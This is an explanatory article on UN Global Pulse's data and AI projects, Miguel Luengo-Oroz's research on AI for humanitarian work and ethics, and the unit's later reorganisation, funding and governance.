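# UN Global Pulse after Robert Kirkpatrick: Miguel Luengo-Oroz's work on AI and the turn to foresight and UN reform

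## Global Pulse under Robert Kirkpatrick and the arrival of its first data scientist, 2009 to 2018

UN Global Pulse is an innovation unit in the Executive Office of the UN Secretary-General. The UN created it in 2009 to find out whether governments and aid agencies could use "big data" to learn how people were faring in time to help them. Robert Kirkpatrick, a technologist who had worked at Microsoft, directed it for roughly its first decade. Miguel Luengo-Oroz, an engineer from northern Spain, joined in 2011 as its first data scientist and later led its data science. In 2022, the unit became the Secretary-General's Innovation Lab.

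### Why the UN wanted faster data

In 2009, as the financial crisis spread, world leaders asked Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, how it was affecting people in the countries where the UN works, and he had little to tell them. According to UN News' *The UN body with its finger on the pulse of sustainable development*, governments had only household surveys, censuses and similar statistics that were three to five years old, and UN agencies had nothing on the scale needed to fill the gap. In *Secretary-General's remarks at General Assembly Briefing on the Global Pulse Initiative*, Ban complained that hard evidence from households too often arrived after the harm was done. Companies were already studying their customers in real time, and he wanted the UN to do the same for people who were losing jobs or going hungry.

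At Global Pulse, big data meant the records people leave behind in daily life. Kirkpatrick sorted them into what people say (on social media, on the radio, in online news) and what people do (calls, airtime purchases, card payments, letters and parcels). Big data also included satellite images. The United Nations (2018) gave the example in its magazine, the *UN Chronicle*, of roofing materials, which are visible from space and are a rough sign of poverty.

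For a project in central Africa, Global Pulse and the World Food Programme compared airtime spending in tens of millions of anonymous phone records with 7,000 household surveys of food consumption and poverty. Airtime spending correlated closely with poverty, and Kirkpatrick told UN News that an unexplained drop could serve as an early warning. The method still depends on surveys, because without them nobody can tell what a given level of spending means or notice that its relationship to poverty has changed.

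In September 2015 UN member states adopted the 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030. The unit now had a second use for its data: measuring progress toward the goals between surveys.

### Kirkpatrick's programme

Kirkpatrick arrived in early 2010. He had helped found the humanitarian systems teams at Microsoft and at Groove Networks, a software company that Microsoft bought, and he ran the unit somewhat like a start-up. "We're trying to track unemployment and disease as if it were a brand," he told The New York Times in *Searching Big Data for 'Digital Smoke Signals'* (2013). The unit then had 11 people in New York and seven in Jakarta. It had grown to 75 people by the time Garcia, of the advisory firm Brunswick, interviewed him about eight and a half years into the project.

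The unit called its offices Pulse Labs and opened the one in Jakarta in 2012. UN accounts differ by a year on when the other two opened. Kirkpatrick's 2014 slide deck, *UN Global Pulse*, dates New York to 2010 and Kampala to 2013, while the *UN Chronicle* article gives 2009 and 2014. A joint project was supposed to start from a need that a UN agency had described and then pass through four phases. Staff looked for a relevant signal in the data, tested it against official figures, built a software prototype, and tried the tool in an operational setting.

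This work depended on companies, because phone operators, banks and social networks held most of the data. Kirkpatrick called for "data philanthropy", in which companies would contribute customer data, stripped of identifying details, for public purposes. He argued that it was in their own interest, since prosperous communities make better markets. In an early and large example, the French operator Orange released 2.5 billion records of calls and texts among five million anonymous users in Ivory Coast and invited researchers to compete with ideas for using them. An IBM team won the development category by showing that small changes to Abidjan's bus network could cut the average commute by 10%. Before the release, Orange had computer experts at three European universities probe the data and suggest better security. Even so, an Orange vice president described the exercise to The New York Times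 as a gray zone with risks. Nineteen mobile operators had joined a data programme run by their trade association, the GSMA, by 2018.

The programme's second strand was privacy and its third was adoption, which went slowest. Indonesia installed Pulse Lab Jakarta's Haze Gazer, a tool for tracking forest and peatland fires, in its president's situation room. But after nine years of work, the unit conceded in its *UN Chronicle* article that there were too few compelling examples of big data tools operating at scale.

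### Luengo-Oroz and the case for adding to official statistics

Luengo-Oroz took engineering degrees in Spain and France and a master's in cognitive science, and in 2003 he wrote a program that composed poetry. His doctorate applied mathematical models to biology. In *Pathways to Impact*, he told Hewitt that the result was something like Google Earth for the first 1,000 cells of a vertebrate embryo. In 2011 he applied for a post at Global Pulse and became, by his account, the first data scientist at any international organisation. UN Geneva's official biography, *Miguel Luengo-Oroz*, says only that he was the first at the UN. The UN had no job descriptions for data scientists, so Global Pulse wrote them, and the first openings drew few candidates. He later led the data science team across New York, Jakarta and Kampala.

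Alongside his UN job, Luengo-Oroz built MalariaSpot, an online game. In the standard test for malaria, a technician counts parasites in a blood smear under a microscope, which can take 20 minutes. In *Crowdsourcing Malaria Parasite Quantification*, Luengo-Oroz, Arranz and Frean (2012) asked whether untrained volunteers could do the counting. Players had one minute to click on every parasite in a digitised image, and they lost time for each wrong click. They played 12,105 games in the first month.

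A voting rule then combined the games, counting an object as a parasite if at least X out of Y players had clicked on it. Because a low X lets in false alarms and a high X misses real parasites, the researchers chose the X that gave the largest gap between the true and false detection rates for each group size. The gap was 90% with seven games and three votes. It reached 99% with 22 games, or with 13 if the players had already completed one level. The results fitted the formula 1 − e^−(0.69 + 0.24g + 0.13gt), where g is the number of games and t the minutes of training, so a minute of training raised each game's contribution to the exponent by about half. In one image, players kept clicking on a parasite that the expert key had missed.

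The test measured parasite counting in 28 images, all of infected blood. Diagnosis is harder because it requires establishing whether any parasites are present and which species they are. Luengo-Oroz and colleagues drew no conclusion about very light infections.

In *5 Q's for Miguel Luengo-Oroz, Chief Scientist at UN Global Pulse*, an interview from August 2016, Kostura suggested a contrast between big data and official statistics. Luengo-Oroz rejected the word "contrast" and said the new sources should complement the old ones. He divided the new sources into four kinds: what citizens answer when asked (by mobile survey, for instance), what they say in public, what they do when they use digital services, and what sensors pick up from human activity, such as air pollution. He also saw a use for old-fashioned sources. With the University of Cambridge and the Universal Postal Union, his team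 had combined postal flows with data on trade and flights to approximate national indicators of well-being, an approach he thought most useful where digital traces are scarce. His position is more modest and easier to defend than the one in Kirkpatrick's slides, which presented digital services as sensor networks for measuring human well-being.

### The Kampala radio tool, step by step

Digital traces were scarce in rural Uganda. In the 2014 census, 55% of households named radio as their main source of information and 7% named the internet. People phoned in to talk shows to complain about clinics or report floods. Pulse Lab Kampala estimated that 216 stations broadcast about 7.5 million words a day, and it set out to search these broadcasts. Two of its staff, Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis (2017), give the fullest account in *Using Machine Learning to Analyse Radio Content in Uganda*.

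Recording radio broadcasts was the easier part of the work. The lab connected small, cheap Raspberry Pi computers to FM antennas in Kampala and in Gulu, the main town in northern Uganda, and a program filtered out music and other non-speech sound.

Turning the speech into text took two years. A speech recogniser needs recordings with exact transcripts, a pronunciation dictionary, and a large body of text to learn which words tend to follow others. Almost none of this existed for Luganda and Acholi, the main languages around the two sites. Engineers at Stellenbosch University in South Africa worked with about nine hours of transcribed training speech in each. They had 109 million words of newspaper text for English and about one million words of text for Luganda. For Acholi the major resource was a translation of the Bible, as the engineer Thomas Niesler told KPBS's *Turn On, Tune In, Transcribe*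 (2016), and its language is not much like that of talk radio. The first version of the recogniser transcribed about two words in ten correctly.

The later version of the software got roughly half the words wrong in both Luganda and Acholi, but sources differ on which language it handled better. Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis report that it correctly recognized about 50 words in 100 in Luganda and 60 in Acholi. In the engineers' own tests, Acholi did worse. Menon, Saeb and colleagues (2017), in *Radio-browsing for Developmental Monitoring in Uganda*, measured best word error rates of 52% for Luganda and 57.5% for Acholi. They separately estimated keyword error rates in live recordings at 50–60% for Luganda and 40–50% for Acholi. These estimates are much closer to the lab's figures, so the lab may have reported keyword results as word results.

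A topic search can still work despite that, because people who talk about a subject use several of its words. The lab wrote three lists of terms for each topic. The health filter flagged any passage with *omusawo* (doctor) or *eddagala* (medicine). *Obulamu* (health or life) counted as supporting evidence, but the filter excluded passages with the phrase *okulya obulamu*, literally "eating life", which means enjoying oneself. Each day the software produced a list of matches, ranked by the number of keywords.

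Analysts then listened to the clips, rejected the false ones, translated the rest literally into English, and entered them in a database with the topic and the type of speaker. By the time of the report they had reviewed 80,166 matches, of which about 96% were irrelevant. Advertisements made up 23%. From what remained, the analysts fully transcribed, translated and categorised 873 passages, and all the pilot studies are based on these. The whole process, from broadcast to analysis, took 8 to 24 hours.

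The lab ran five pilots with UN agencies, ministries and a charity. Their results vary a good deal:

- **Refugees.** In mid-2016, as people fled South Sudan, the lab followed what Ugandans said about the new arrivals. Acceptance was high at first, with worries about disease, farmland and firewood. The analysts also found talk of cholera in refugee settlements two days before the government announced the outbreak. That is the tool's best result, though Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis describe no response that began earlier because of it.
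- **Small disasters.** The UN Development Programme and the prime minister's office wanted reports of hailstorms, lightning and floods too minor for official records. The lab found plenty in the north and less in the central region. Only 36% of reports gave a location and 18% a figure for losses. UN Global Pulse's *Using machine learning to analyse radio content in Uganda*, the lab's web page on the pilots, nevertheless presents the exercise as proof that radio reports contain the location and the extent of damage.
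- **Health services.** Callers complained at length about poor facilities and about doctors who took medicine from public hospitals to their own clinics.
- **Malaria.** This one failed. Callers seldom used the word, and the Luganda term, *omusujja*, means any fever.
- **A radio campaign.** Save the Children wanted to know how often stations played its campaign song. The software caught 23 of 34 plays, with no false alarms.

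It is less clear how far the tool got beyond pilots. The UN Development Group announced in a post, *Using Machine Learning to Accelerate Sustainable Development Solutions in Uganda*, that the tool was fully operational in two regions, but the lab's September 2017 report still describes a prototype, with a large demonstration to follow in 2018.

The UN also wanted a Somali version, urgently enough that the engineers had to work with only 1.57 hours of annotated radio speech, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Humanitarian Applications in Somali* (2018). In *Fast ASR-free and almost zero-resource keyword spotting using DTW and CNNs*, Menon, Kamper and colleagues (2018) tried to do without transcripts. They recorded 24 speakers saying 40 keywords, 34 minutes in all, and used a slow matching method to score a larger body of unlabelled speech against those recordings. They then trained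 a neural network to reproduce the scores. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.64, compared with 0.54 for one trained on the keywords alone and 0.75 for the slow method. It processed ten hours of audio in five minutes, while the slow method took 15 hours. But 0.64 is a weak score, and the test used South African news in English, which is much clearer audio than a phone-in show.

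### Privacy, and the people the data miss

Critics worried that the records belonged to people who had never agreed to this use, and that people without phones left no records. Ugandans raised similar concerns with KPBS about the lab's radio monitoring. Lindsey Kukunda, a journalist who had worked at several stations, thought radio was the right place to listen but feared spying, and pointed out that in a small country someone may recognise a caller's voice. Jeff Wokulira Ssebaggala, who ran the internet freedom group Unwanted Witness, doubted that the lab would hear much of value, because stations censored themselves for fear of the government.

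John Quinn, the data scientist who led the radio project, replied that the system kept only relevant passages and would release them only as aggregated, anonymous findings. The lab also restricted access and discarded irrelevant recordings when a pilot ended. But the web page on the pilots prints verbatim quotations. One of them, about a local official's father who urged young men to poison elephants, appears twice, and only one version masks the place name.

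Radio was the unit's response to the coverage problem because it reached people whom social media did not, but it helped only partly. Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis found that men called in far more often than women, and older men more often than young people, and that the price of a call could keep the poorest from calling. Survey statisticians correct such imbalances by giving more weight to under-represented groups. This can't be done when callers are anonymous, so the tool can show that a complaint exists but not how common it is. The lab accepted this limitation and recommended using radio alongside surveys and other sources.

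To address privacy concerns, Global Pulse set up an advisory group of outside experts and a checklist for weighing a project's risks against its benefits. From September 2016, it also co-chaired the UN Privacy Policy Group with the UN's technology office, according to UN CEB's *Personal Data Protection and Privacy*. About 30 UN bodies took part, including the refugee agency, UNICEF and the World Health Organization. The group drafted a common set of privacy principles, which the UN system's High-Level Committee on Management adopted on 11 October 2018.

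UN CEB's *Principles on Personal Data Protection and Privacy* sets out ten principles. A UN organisation should process personal data fairly and for a specified purpose, collect no more than it needs, keep the data no longer than necessary, and store it securely. Where possible, it should also tell people what it is doing with their data. Consent is one permitted ground for processing, but an organisation may rely instead on its mandate or on the person's best interests. The text "encourages" organisations to comply and leaves each to set up its own means of accountability, with no outside body to hear complaints.

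The principles also apply only loosely to Global Pulse's own work. Any binding force they have is limited to information about identifiable people, and the unit's policy was to use data with no personal identifiers. For such data the principles are an optional benchmark, even where a group could be harmed. The *UN Chronicle* article acknowledged two months later that no international standard existed for anonymising and sharing big data in the industries that mattered most. It also argued that leaving the data unused was at least as great a risk as misusing them, because preventable harm would then occur. Luengo-Oroz would carry this argument into his writing on AI.

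## Miguel Luengo-Oroz on AI for development and AI ethics, 2018 to 2023

By 2019, Luengo-Oroz was arguing that AI research could do far more for the Sustainable Development Goals than it did, as Global Pulse had argued about data. He made the case to researchers at that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in a talk titled *Translating AI Research into operational impact to achieve the Sustainable Development Goals*. He told them that the UN was feeding 80 million people and supplying vaccines to 45% of the world's children. His examples came from Global Pulse, which had followed attitudes to refugees on social media, mapped where people went after disasters, used financial transactions to study recovery from shocks, and built the radio tool in Uganda. His abstract described the obstacles only in general terms, as "operational realities" and the global policy environment,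 but the papers he wrote with colleagues are more specific.

### Mapping refugee camps

Aid agencies often need to know how many shelters a refugee settlement has. Analysts used to mark each one by hand on a satellite image, which could take several days because a settlement can have tens of thousands of structures. *PulseSatellite* (Logar, Bullock et al., 2020) describes a tool that splits the job between an analyst and a neural network. Global Pulse built the tool with UNOSAT, the UN's satellite analysis programme.

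The network learned from images of 12 settlements, which experts had cut into small tiles and annotated. For a new camp, it drafts an outline of every structure. An analyst corrects the outlines on some of the tiles, and the network retrains on those corrections and maps the camp again. Analysts can keep the adapted network as a starting point for similar places, so a general shelter model can be adapted first to deserts and then to a particular camp.

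In independent tests, the second round of training raised the completion rate from 77.3% to 94.7%. If completion means the share of a camp's structures that were mapped, the network went from missing almost one in four to about one in twenty. "User accuracy" was 94.4%, which in remote sensing normally means that about 94 of every 100 mapped structures were really there. Logar and colleagues considered this good enough for humanitarian work, but they don't say how many camps were in the tests. They expected the tool to save analysts a drastic amount of time, but didn't time analysts with and without it.

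An analyst needed several hours to map a flood by hand, and the tool took minutes. Its overall accuracy was above 90% on images from Bangladesh and Somalia, about the same as the manual method. Overall accuracy can make a flood map seem better than it is, though, because much of an image is usually dry land and every correctly labeled dry pixel counts toward the score.

Pilots in Africa and the Middle East showed why a human analyst had to stay involved. New images varied too much for any fixed model, and a false detection in a crisis can lead to deaths. PulseSatellite's networks are now old technology, and researchers have moved on from counting shelters to estimating how many people have left a place. *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring* (2026) cites one method that does this for Ukraine by detecting cars in satellite images. Its conclusion still refers to AI's "transformative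 potential", which suggests that the field has yet to prove itself. Global Pulse later moved into damage assessment through the DISHA partnership.

### A speechwriter for $7.80

PulseSatellite worked because a network trained for one task can be adapted to another with little extra training. The same is true of language models, and two of the tool's developers, Bullock and Luengo-Oroz, had already shown how little it would cost to misuse one. In *Automated Speech Generation from UN General Assembly Statements* (2019), they took a model that had learned general English from Wikipedia and trained it further on 7,507 speeches by political leaders at the General Assembly between 1970 and 2015. The extra training took less than 13 hours on rented processors and cost as little as $7.80.

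They then typed the first words of a speech and let the model write the next few sentences. On regular UN subjects such as disarmament, about 90% of the passages were coherent and in the right style. Inflammatory passages took several attempts, and about 60% were acceptable.

Both percentages are the researchers' own estimates, since they did not test whether readers could spot the fakes. The printed samples are also weaker than the percentages suggest. In a statement on an attack in Mogadishu, the speaker wants Somalia's children to be "left alone in the process of rebuilding their societies". Another sample starts with an opening typed by a person, which calls refugees terrorists and contains most of the hatred. By the third sentence the text refers to "a humanitarian duty", because the training speeches were so diplomatic.

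But the experiment was meant to show how cheaply and easily AI could generate speeches. Bullock and Luengo-Oroz described how someone could forge a leader's speech, make a fake video of the leader delivering it at the UN, and flood social media with machine-written news reports about it before anyone checked the official transcript. They wanted institutions to monitor AI-generated text and plan for such forgeries, and they said laws on AI were urgently needed. OpenAI was then withholding its most advanced text generator for fear of misuse, and Bullock and Luengo-Oroz predicted that others would reproduce it within a few months. OpenAI released the full model that November. Chatbots now write better speeches without special training, so the experiment is outdated, but the forgery it warned about has become much easier.

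### Solidarity as a principle for AI

Luengo-Oroz also worried about a flood of fakes in a one-page letter to *Nature Machine Intelligence* that October, *Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of AI* (Luengo-Oroz, 2019). The letter started from other researchers' finding that only six of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines mentioned solidarity. He found this surprising because more than 30% of the world's constitutions mention it.

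He defined solidarity as "the equal and just sharing of prosperity and burdens". For AI, this meant that societies should redistribute the productivity it adds and make sure AI does not increase inequality. It also meant that developers should assess a system's long-term effects before they build or deploy it.

Most guidelines asked instead for trustworthy AI, meaning systems that are transparent, unbiased, accountable and safe. Luengo-Oroz called for "humanity centric" AI in *AI, Solidarity and the Future of Humanity*, an interview with Ashoka, the network of social entrepreneurs that had elected him a fellow in 2013. In the full conversation, reposted on the website YouMeWe, he accepted that trustworthiness was necessary but said it "basically means technology working as it should". He pointed out that genetic engineering can also work exactly as intended, and that this doesn't make it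 acceptable to create chimeras.

Fairness falls short for the same reason. It concerns how a system treats the people whose cases it handles. A program that diagnoses a disease equally well in every group of patients is fair in that sense, but it would still fail his test if the company kept all the income and the doctors who trained it got nothing.

In that case, he proposed that doctors who teach a program to recognise a disease be paid a royalty each time it makes a diagnosis, as musicians are when someone plays their song. He also wanted developers to release useful models as public goods and to weigh a model's carbon emissions against its expected benefits, and he asked whether it was reasonable to emit tons of carbon dioxide to teach a machine to tell cats from dogs.

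Luengo-Oroz suggested that governments might tax robots or automation, and might ban some technologies in advance, perhaps including facial recognition, until their effects were clear. He said they should agree to ban lethal autonomous weapons and prepare to declare "global AI emergencies", in which the international community would come to a country's aid. His example was an election day on which thousands of deepfake videos of ethnic violence circulate in a country with a history of genocide.

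Governments could enforce part of this, since they already levy taxes and ban products. Royalties are harder to enforce because a trained model keeps no record of whose data led to a particular answer, and the letter contains no method for working it out. An emergency declaration would require states to agree on who may declare one and what happens next. The World Health Organization can declare health emergencies under a binding treaty, but Luengo-Oroz acknowledged in the interview that no such mechanism existed for AI.

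He expected change to begin with citizens, who would notice that companies were taking their data for nothing. New businesses would then win customers by sharing their income, large companies would follow, and regulation would come last. This seems optimistic, because a company that pays royalties has higher costs than one that doesn't, and its customers may never notice the difference. By June 2022 he was looking at ways to change those costs. Ashoka's *Tech for Human Agency Principles* describes a three-day meeting in Spain where he and four other fellows worked out policy ideas, including a tax on the polarization that platforms cause and measures to make "dirty" data centers too expensive to run.

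### AI against COVID-19

Luengo-Oroz's letter had listed tools for managing pandemics among the AI models he wanted developers to share as public goods, and the COVID-19 pandemic began within months. *Mapping the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Applications against COVID-19* (Bullock, Luccioni and colleagues, 2020) surveyed AI researchers' responses, and Luengo-Oroz was its last-named author. The survey sorted the work into molecular, clinical and societal scales, a scheme inspired by his earlier research on digital reconstructions of living organisms.

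At the molecular scale, DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted the structures of six proteins related to the virus. Another group had used a network of known links among drugs, proteins and diseases to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. Clinical projects mostly aimed to detect the disease in chest scans or predict which patients would get worse. At the societal scale, two researchers took the standard epidemic equations, which model how people go from susceptible to infected to recovered, and added a term for the strength of quarantine. They then used a neural network to estimate from Wuhan's daily figures how that term had changed over time.

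By August 2020, more than 1,000 coronavirus papers mentioned AI or machine learning in their titles or abstracts, but Bullock and colleagues judged very few of the systems they reviewed mature enough for operational use. *Artificial intelligence vs COVID-19* (Naudé, 2020), an independent assessment from April, had likewise concluded that AI had made no impact so far, held back by both too little data and too much.

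Luccioni, Bullock and colleagues (2020) followed up with *Considerations, Good Practices, Risks and Pitfalls in Developing AI Solutions Against COVID-19*, which reviewed the obstacles at each of the three scales. They found clinical work furthest along. Some hospitals had approved imaging tools to help sort patients or assist radiologists, but many imaging studies used small, badly balanced datasets, and most had no plan for fitting the tools into a hospital's routine. Few of the proposed drugs had reached formal evaluation, because making and testing compounds is slow and expensive and many of the researchers had no laboratory support. Two vaccine candidates that involved machine learning had been cleared for clinical evaluation, but the companies published too little to show how much machine learning had contributed. Research on misinformation relied heavily on social media and on English,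 so it missed what people were hearing on the radio.

Luccioni and colleagues advised against systems that make decisions from data without human involvement, at least while knowledge of the virus was changing fast. They also wanted developers to compare each AI model with simpler, traditional methods before claiming an advantage.

In the earlier survey, Bullock and colleagues called for international cooperation. They wanted open repositories of models and anonymised clinical data, so that countries with less capacity could adapt proven tools and spend their effort on local problems. They saw a trained model as a compact way to share knowledge, provided it runs on modest computers. Their proposal put the solidarity argument into practical form. The main difficulty, described in the follow-up, is that a model from one country may fail in another, where testing, demography and customs differ.

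The survey covers only the first hundred days of 2020. Of its examples, baricitinib has the strongest support from later evidence. Trials confirmed that it helped patients in hospital, and US regulators approved it for them in 2022.

### When one system's error becomes another's lesson

Ethics guidelines usually treat an AI system as if it worked alone. Aylett-Bullock and Luengo-Oroz (2022), in *Multi-AI Complex Systems in Humanitarian Response*, argued that this no longer matched how agencies worked, because one organisation's output was becoming another's input. (Aylett-Bullock is Joseph Bullock, under a later surname.) They traced what could happen after a flood:

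1. A satellite company uses AI to select and clean its images. An analyst receives them and uses a second AI system to draw a flood map.
2. Another team feeds the map into a third system, which identifies the people most affected and plans a route to them.
3. The response team follows the route, and local people say it has come to the wrong place. The route planner made the mistake. But the team also has a copy of the flood map, blames the map, and sends the analyst a correction.
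4. The analyst's model, which had been right, learns from the false correction and gets worse.
5. The next flood map has errors in it, so the next route is worse too. This time the team complains to the route planners, and their model now learns from a mistake that was in the map.

Everyone in this story acts in good faith, and each model could have passed its own ethics review. Responsibility is also hard to assign, since the route planners can fairly say they acted on the best information they had.

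Aylett-Bullock and Luengo-Oroz proposed giving each such network an "owner", who would oversee the whole even without controlling every part. The organisations involved would tell each other which data and model versions they were using and run stress tests together. Their proposal left open the harder question of what conditions make a combination of safe systems unsafe.

Their flood example is hypothetical, and they cite no real emergency that went wrong in this way. But the weakness they describe also applies to their own earlier work, PulseSatellite, which improves by learning from corrections and will learn something false from a bad one. The question has become more practical since 2022, because AI systems that hand work to one another are now common.

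### "Not yet ready"

Luengo-Oroz's most sceptical paper on the subject was *Are machine learning technologies ready to be used for humanitarian work* (Sekara, Karsai and colleagues, 2023), which found that the tools were not ready for large-scale use. Its nine authors came from UNICEF, the UN refugee agency, Global Pulse and several universities.

Part of the trouble is that statisticians collect development data for policymakers to read. Two surveys in the same country may define poverty differently, one by comparison with average income and the other by whether a household can afford food and shelter. Most surveys give locations only by district, and only a minority include a file showing the district boundaries at the time. Without that file, a researcher can't reliably match the survey to satellite images or phone records.

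Models also often perform poorly in places or periods other than those they were trained on. One that estimated wealth from phone records in Rwanda could not be applied to Afghanistan, although another team successfully repeated in the Philippines a method first tried in five African countries. Sekara and colleagues trained a model to estimate poverty from one month of Iraqi phone data and tested it on each of the following five months, and its performance dropped sharply. They plotted the results relative to the starting point, so the plot shows the drop but not how well the model performed initially. Still, if the relationship between phone data and poverty shifts within months, that is a serious problem for Global Pulse's early hope of estimating poverty from airtime purchases.

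They also objected to judging a model by a single average. A tool can be right 80% of the time overall but 10% of the time in poor regions, the places an aid agency cares about most. The cases a model gets wrong may be the most useful to examine, because they can point to a group that everyone has overlooked.

They thought the biggest impediment was that few AI specialists work in aid organisations and few aid specialists work in AI. Models have become far more capable since 2023, but this progress does not repair old survey files or produce data about people who leave no digital trace.

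### The UN's principles and his later career

Between those two papers, the UN system agreed on rules for its own use of AI. An inter-agency working group produced the UN Chief Executives Board's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), with UNESCO and the UN Secretariat's technology office leading the drafting. A committee approved the text in July and the board endorsed it in September. The ten principles cover harm, purpose and proportionality, safety, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency, accountability, and inclusion. The list omits solidarity but includes sustainability, which Luengo-Oroz had also asked for in his Ashoka interview.

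In *Annual Report 2022*, Global Pulse's own publication, Womack and McKinsey call the unit a "key actor" in the group and credit it with providing technical guidance alongside the UN refugee agency. The board's announcement mentions UNESCO and the technology office but not Global Pulse. Neither account of the drafting names Luengo-Oroz, so Global Pulse's contribution to the principles should be credited to the unit rather than to him.

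He has since returned to medical diagnosis, the subject of his malaria game. While still at the UN, he founded Spotlab, a company that combines mobile phones, 3D printing and AI to diagnose diseases. It now also does research for drug makers. An undated speaker biography from Infoshare, a Polish technology conference, lists him as Spotlab's chief executive, a professor at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, and the UN's former chief data scientist. The biography gives his time at the UN as a decade, which would have ended around 2021, but the papers from 2022 and 2023 still list Global Pulse as his affiliation.

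## The change of leadership and purpose, 2020 to 2023

Between 2020 and 2023, while Luengo-Oroz and his colleagues were working out what AI could do for aid agencies, the UN reorganised Global Pulse, the unit that employed them. Global Pulse gained an office in Finland, a wider mandate and a trust fund, and it shrank its headquarters. Its founding director also left, though exactly when he left and who replaced him are hard to establish.

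### Who ran the unit

Kirkpatrick was still director in 2019, according to *Robert Kirkpatrick*, a speaker page for that year's conference at the Milken Institute, a US think tank. A newer Milken Institute biography, online around the time of its 2024 conference, calls him the founding executive director and says he led Global Pulse for 12 years from 2010. By that count he left in about 2022, the year Global Pulse became the Innovation Lab. The newer biography lists him as a senior adviser at FasterCures, the institute's centre for medical research. The World Economic Forum's undated page, *Robert Kirkpatrick*, has a 2026 copyright line and still gives his title as director, so it does not help date his departure.

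His successor is harder to identify, because documents about the unit mention a director but don't name one. The trust fund terms that UN Global Pulse (2023) issued in April 2023 give the "Global Pulse Director" a place on a committee. UNOPS, the agency that hires staff and runs projects for other UN bodies, refers to priorities "as directed by the UNGP Executive Director" in an undated job advertisement, *Senior Programme Manager*. A March 2026 copy of UN Global Pulse's team page lists 50 people, including the heads of the Finnish, Ugandan and Asia-Pacific offices, but no director.

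There is also no dated confirmation that Chris Earney took over. He co-founded the UN refugee agency's innovation service in 2012, and re:publica's *Chris Earney*, a 2019 conference biography, describes him as its interim head. The record has no information on acting directors or deputies either.

That leaves open whether Kirkpatrick shaped the change or left because of it. The evidence for the role of the Secretary-General's own staff is much better.

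### From crisis data to "UN 2.0"

UN Global Pulse's *About us* dates the new role to 2022, but the change began earlier. A foreword in Pulse Lab Jakarta's *Annual Report 2020* already mentions a "renewed mandate as a cross-pillar hub for experimentation" and the unit's integration into the Executive Office. The pillars are the UN's main lines of work: development, humanitarian aid, human rights and peace. According to a UNOPS job notice, the mandate came from a realignment of the UN's innovation work, overseen by the Executive Office and a review team from across the pillars, who wanted Global Pulse to lead on innovation for all of them.

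So the review was probably under way before September 2021, when Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, his programme for global cooperation over the next 25 years. One of its 12 commitments was to upgrade the UN. To do this, Guterres wanted the organisation to improve in five areas, which became the Quintet of Change: data, digital technology, innovation, strategic foresight and behavioural science (the study of how people make decisions). A 2023 policy brief set out the wider programme, UN 2.0, which UN Global Pulse sums up as a forward-looking culture and cutting-edge skills.

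Global Pulse had spent most of its first decade on data and digital technology, but now had to offer all five skills to the rest of the UN. According to Womack and McKinsey, in the strategy it finished in mid-2022, the unit criticised the UN for short-term thinking and working in silos. It set three goals: to advance digital innovations, help develop global frameworks for them, and help transform the UN.

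Much of the foresight expertise came from Finland. The Finnish foreign ministry and the UN's technology office opened a technology lab there in December 2018, as the ministry announced in *UN Technology Innovation Lab benefits greatly from Finnish innovation ecosystems*. The lab later passed to Global Pulse. NordenBladet's *Finland nominated its 1000th UN Junior Professional Officer* dates the transfer to 2020, and UN Global Pulse's *2020 Annual Report* lists Finland as a new lab, but the trust fund's terms give 2021. The later date may refer to the lab's formal change of name. The Executive Office notified Finland of the change on 6 December 2021, according to the ministry's treaty notice, *Utrikesministeriets meddelande om ändring av namnet på Förenta nationernas laboratorium* (2022). The ministry's *UNICEF innovation activities to Finland* says the office specialises in foresight.

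In 2022 Global Pulse cut back its New York headquarters while the teams in Helsinki, Jakarta and Kampala grew. Womack and McKinsey present this as a way to focus on UN operations and communities on the ground, and IAU's *UN Global Pulse/Innovations Lab* repeats the explanation. Neither gives staff numbers or savings. The explanation fits Jakarta, which was about to become a hub for all of Asia and the Pacific, and Kampala, whose team was looking for work in more countries. It fits Helsinki less well, because the UN runs no aid operation in Finland. By 2023 the Finnish office was increasingly the "knowledge and management hub" of the whole unit, according to the fund's terms. UN Global Pulse's web page says the Finnish foreign ministry was paying for the office, which is a more likely reason for its growth.

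The data work continued, and its results were often more tangible. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some of the data scientists in New York switched to helping the refugee agency estimate where people were going. They compared official figures with movement data from sources such as Meta, the owner of Facebook. Rebeca Moreno Jimenez, a lead data scientist at the agency, told Womack and McKinsey that the resulting maps were "not necessarily super accurate" but showed the trends in real time, which was what she needed. One map showed an out-of-season spike in arrivals at a seaside resort, which led the agency to a group of refugees it had lost track of.

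Global Pulse and its partners had built a simulation of people's daily movements in the Rohingya camps at Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, to test measures against COVID-19. The simulation suggested that patients with mild symptoms could isolate at home without raising the risk of spread, which would leave hospitals free for severe cases. It also suggested that schools could reopen if teachers wore masks and children came in shifts.

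### Who can release the money

The trust fund was meant to give the new role a steadier financial basis, with several donors paying into one pot for an initial five years. It pays for work at three levels:

- **Regional hubs** look for problems and test solutions with governments and UN teams in their part of the world.
- **Global projects**, known as the Global Catalyst, develop solutions that several UN bodies need and then hand them to a permanent owner.
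- **A training hub**, the Global Capability Hub, teaches the Quintet skills and provides expert help, especially to UN bodies without innovation teams of their own.

Global Pulse had handed over tools before. The UN's technology office had taken ownership of the radio tool, and the World Food Programme had turned a monitoring platform from Jakarta into its own, PRISM.

The terms divide control of the fund among several bodies:

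| Body | Who sits on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Operational Steering Committee | The Executive Office (chair), UNOPS, the UN Development Programme, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN's Development Coordination Office; the Global Pulse director and the fund's administrator attend without a vote | Approves strategy, projects and spending |
| Technical Secretariat | Staff in the Executive Office, whose head reports to the committee's chair | Screens proposals and monitors projects |
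| Innovation Advisory Group | Innovation experts and major donors | Recommends and criticises |
| UN Client Group | Mid-level and senior managers from UN bodies | Suggests needs and gives feedback |
| Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office | The fund's administrator | Pays out on the committee's instructions |

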